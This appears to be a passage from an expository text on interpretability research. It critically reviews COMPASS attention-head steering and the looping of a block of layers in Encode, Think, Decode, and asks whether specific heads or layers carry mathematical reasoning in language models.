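### Choosing heads by their effect on the first word

Steering a sign moves the model between two tokens. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) steer a few attention heads for a more useful purpose, to make a model solve more problems.

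They start with a prompt that asks for the answer without intermediate steps. For each training problem, they record every head's output at the last token of the prompt and whether the model then answers correctly. For each head, they compute a direction θ from its average output before wrong answers to its average output before right ones. Even heads with no influence on the answer have such a direction, so the researchers need a way to choose which heads to use.

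An older method, Inference-Time Intervention, trains a probe on each head and steers the heads from which the probe can best predict the property of interest, here whether the answer will be right. COMPASS instead estimates what steering a head would do to the first token of the reply. Let p₊ be the distribution of first tokens in right answers and p₋ the distribution in wrong ones. The score of a head is

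s = (p₊ − p₋) · W_U W_O σθ

where σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, W_O is the head's block of the output projection, and W_U converts the result into logits. Suppose "To" opened 60 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. A head whose direction raised the logit of "To" would then score well. This is direct logit attribution, applied to the change a researcher plans to make.

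Choosing heads by readability often did harm. On MATH-500, the older method lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 42.4 to 23.6 percent and that of Qwen3-4B from 55.2 to 30.6 percent. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the older method could pick heads from any layer and COMPASS picks them only from the end of the network. COMPASS raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test:

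| Model and test | Direct answer | COMPASS | Written steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

These results come from steering eight heads. In a further experiment on Llama and GSM8K, Dutta and colleagues report accuracy of 65.0 percent without steering, 75.1 percent when steering the best head, 80.4 percent with the best two and 81.9 percent with the best four. Steering just one of the model's 1,024 heads therefore produced more than half of the gain from steering four.

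The controls mostly support the claim that the effect depends on the chosen heads and direction. Reversing the direction lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 46.8 percent, far below its unsteered score, and Qwen's on MATH-500 from 77.6 to 28.0 percent. On MATH-500, Llama scored 40.8 percent without steering and 45.0 percent with the chosen heads steered. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1 percent, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7 percent. However, the gain from steering the chosen heads was only 21 problems out of 500, and GSM8K, where Llama gained far more, would have been a stronger test of random heads.

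### Do these heads compute, or start the working?

Steering worked best at the final layer alone for Llama and at the final two of 36 layers for Qwen. This result is partly due to the method. The score, like other direct attribution scores, is biased toward late heads, and every range of layers that Dutta and colleagues compared included the last layer, so they never tested the middle layers alone.

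A head in the last layer is an odd place for reasoning because it can affect later steps only through the next token the model writes. But it can change how the model begins its answer. In one GSM8K problem, Mary has 30 sheep. Half give 1 kilogram of milk a day each, and the other half give 2 kilograms each. Llama answers 15 without steering. With steering, it opens with "To find the total milk collected", calculates 15 and 30, and adds them to get 45. Right answers in the training data tended to open with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, so the procedure had in effect picked heads that promote the opening of a worked solution.

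The lengths of the answers fit this reading. Steered answers were longer on average in all nine combinations, and on GSM8K Llama's grew from 93 tokens to 143. Llama's accuracy with steering was also almost the same as with a prompt that asks for written steps. Steering used fewer tokens than that prompt, which is a practical advantage, but there is no sign that it gave Llama an ability it lacked.

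The obvious check is to leave the heads alone and start the answer with the word "To". *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes a similar experiment with steering vectors, trained one at a time, each in a single layer, to improve performance on reasoning benchmarks. The last-layer vector mainly raised the probability of opening words such as "To" and "Step". Simply starting the answer with such a word recovered 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of that vector's gain. Vectors in earlier layers worked in other ways, so the choice of opening word doesn't explain all steering, but it most likely explains most of the effect for last-layer heads.

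The size of the intervention is another reason not to treat the result as a description of normal processing. In Llama's last layer, Dutta and colleagues shifted each head's output by almost 16 standard deviations, far outside its normal range. This can show that a head is able to set off a derivation, but not that it does so when the model starts one on its own. Removing these heads under a step-by-step prompt would help to test that.

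Steering learned on GSM8K also raised Llama's accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, from 60.4 to 71.1 percent without refitting. Dutta and colleagues take such transfer as evidence that the heads capture a property of the model rather than of one dataset. That seems right, though a general tendency to write out the working would transfer just as well.

### Running a block of layers again

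If some layers do the reasoning, running them more than once might let a model do more reasoning. This tests a location by adding computation, so it avoids the main weakness of deletion, which can ruin an answer for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

Running layers 7 to 10 twice in a row could plausibly change the answer because the second pass can start from the results of the first. Writing out steps also lets lower layers use earlier results, but the model has to compress each result into tokens.

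Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025), in *Encode, Think, Decode*, tried this with OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. To choose which layers to repeat, they measured the average angle by which each layer turns the residual-stream vector on ordinary web text. The angle shrinks quickly over the first layers, stays fairly steady in the middle and grows again towards the end. They used an algorithm that finds bends in a curve to divide the network into 7 layers for encoding, 4 to repeat and 5 for decoding. The repeated layers are 7 to 10, counting from 0, at relative depths of 0.47 to 0.67.

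The researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the last stage of pre-training, about 50 billion tokens, with these layers looped, rather than simply looping them in the finished model. They trained a separate model for each number of passes through the layers, always with the same data and the same number of weights.

| Passes through the block | Layers run per token | GSM8K | MATH | Factual questions |
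|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary model) | 16 | 44.1% | 4.6% | 37.6% |
| 2 | 20 | 51.1% | 5.5% | 38.1% |
| 3 | 24 | 54.4% | 6.2% | 37.6% |
| 4 | 28 | 55.5% | 3.7% | 37.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 56.6% | 4.3% | 38.2% |

The gain on GSM8K is large and grows with every pass, while accuracy on factual questions hardly changes. This contrast would be expected if the repeated layers matter more for working things out than for recalling them. The MATH result is much weaker. Koishekenov and colleagues report a 36 percent relative improvement, but accuracy rose only from 4.6 to 6.2 percent, and with four or five passes the model did worse than the ordinary one. Reading comprehension also improved, from 52.2 to 58.5 percent with five passes, so the benefit is not confined to mathematics.

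These scores are limited as evidence about location in two ways. Repeating any block gives the model more computation, so a claim about layers 7 to 10 in particular depends on how much less the model gains from repeating a different block of four. The weights also kept changing while the block was looping, so the layers may have learned to do something they didn't do before. The scores show that this part of the network can be trained to make good use of repetition, but they don't establish that the original model did its reasoning there.

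The block's position is at least suggestive. It covers the relative depths of the critical layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.48 and 0.58, although Koishekenov and colleagues used no mathematical problems to choose it. But it lies well before the critical layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, which is at 0.85. A more direct test would repeat the layers around each critical layer in these two models, without retraining, and compare the scores with those from repeating other blocks of the same size.

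*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to loop from the start, using several billion parameters, and the model performed better when it ran the loop for longer at test time. This result shows that repeated depth is useful, but it does not show where reasoning is located in an ordinary model, because the designers chose in advance which layers would repeat.
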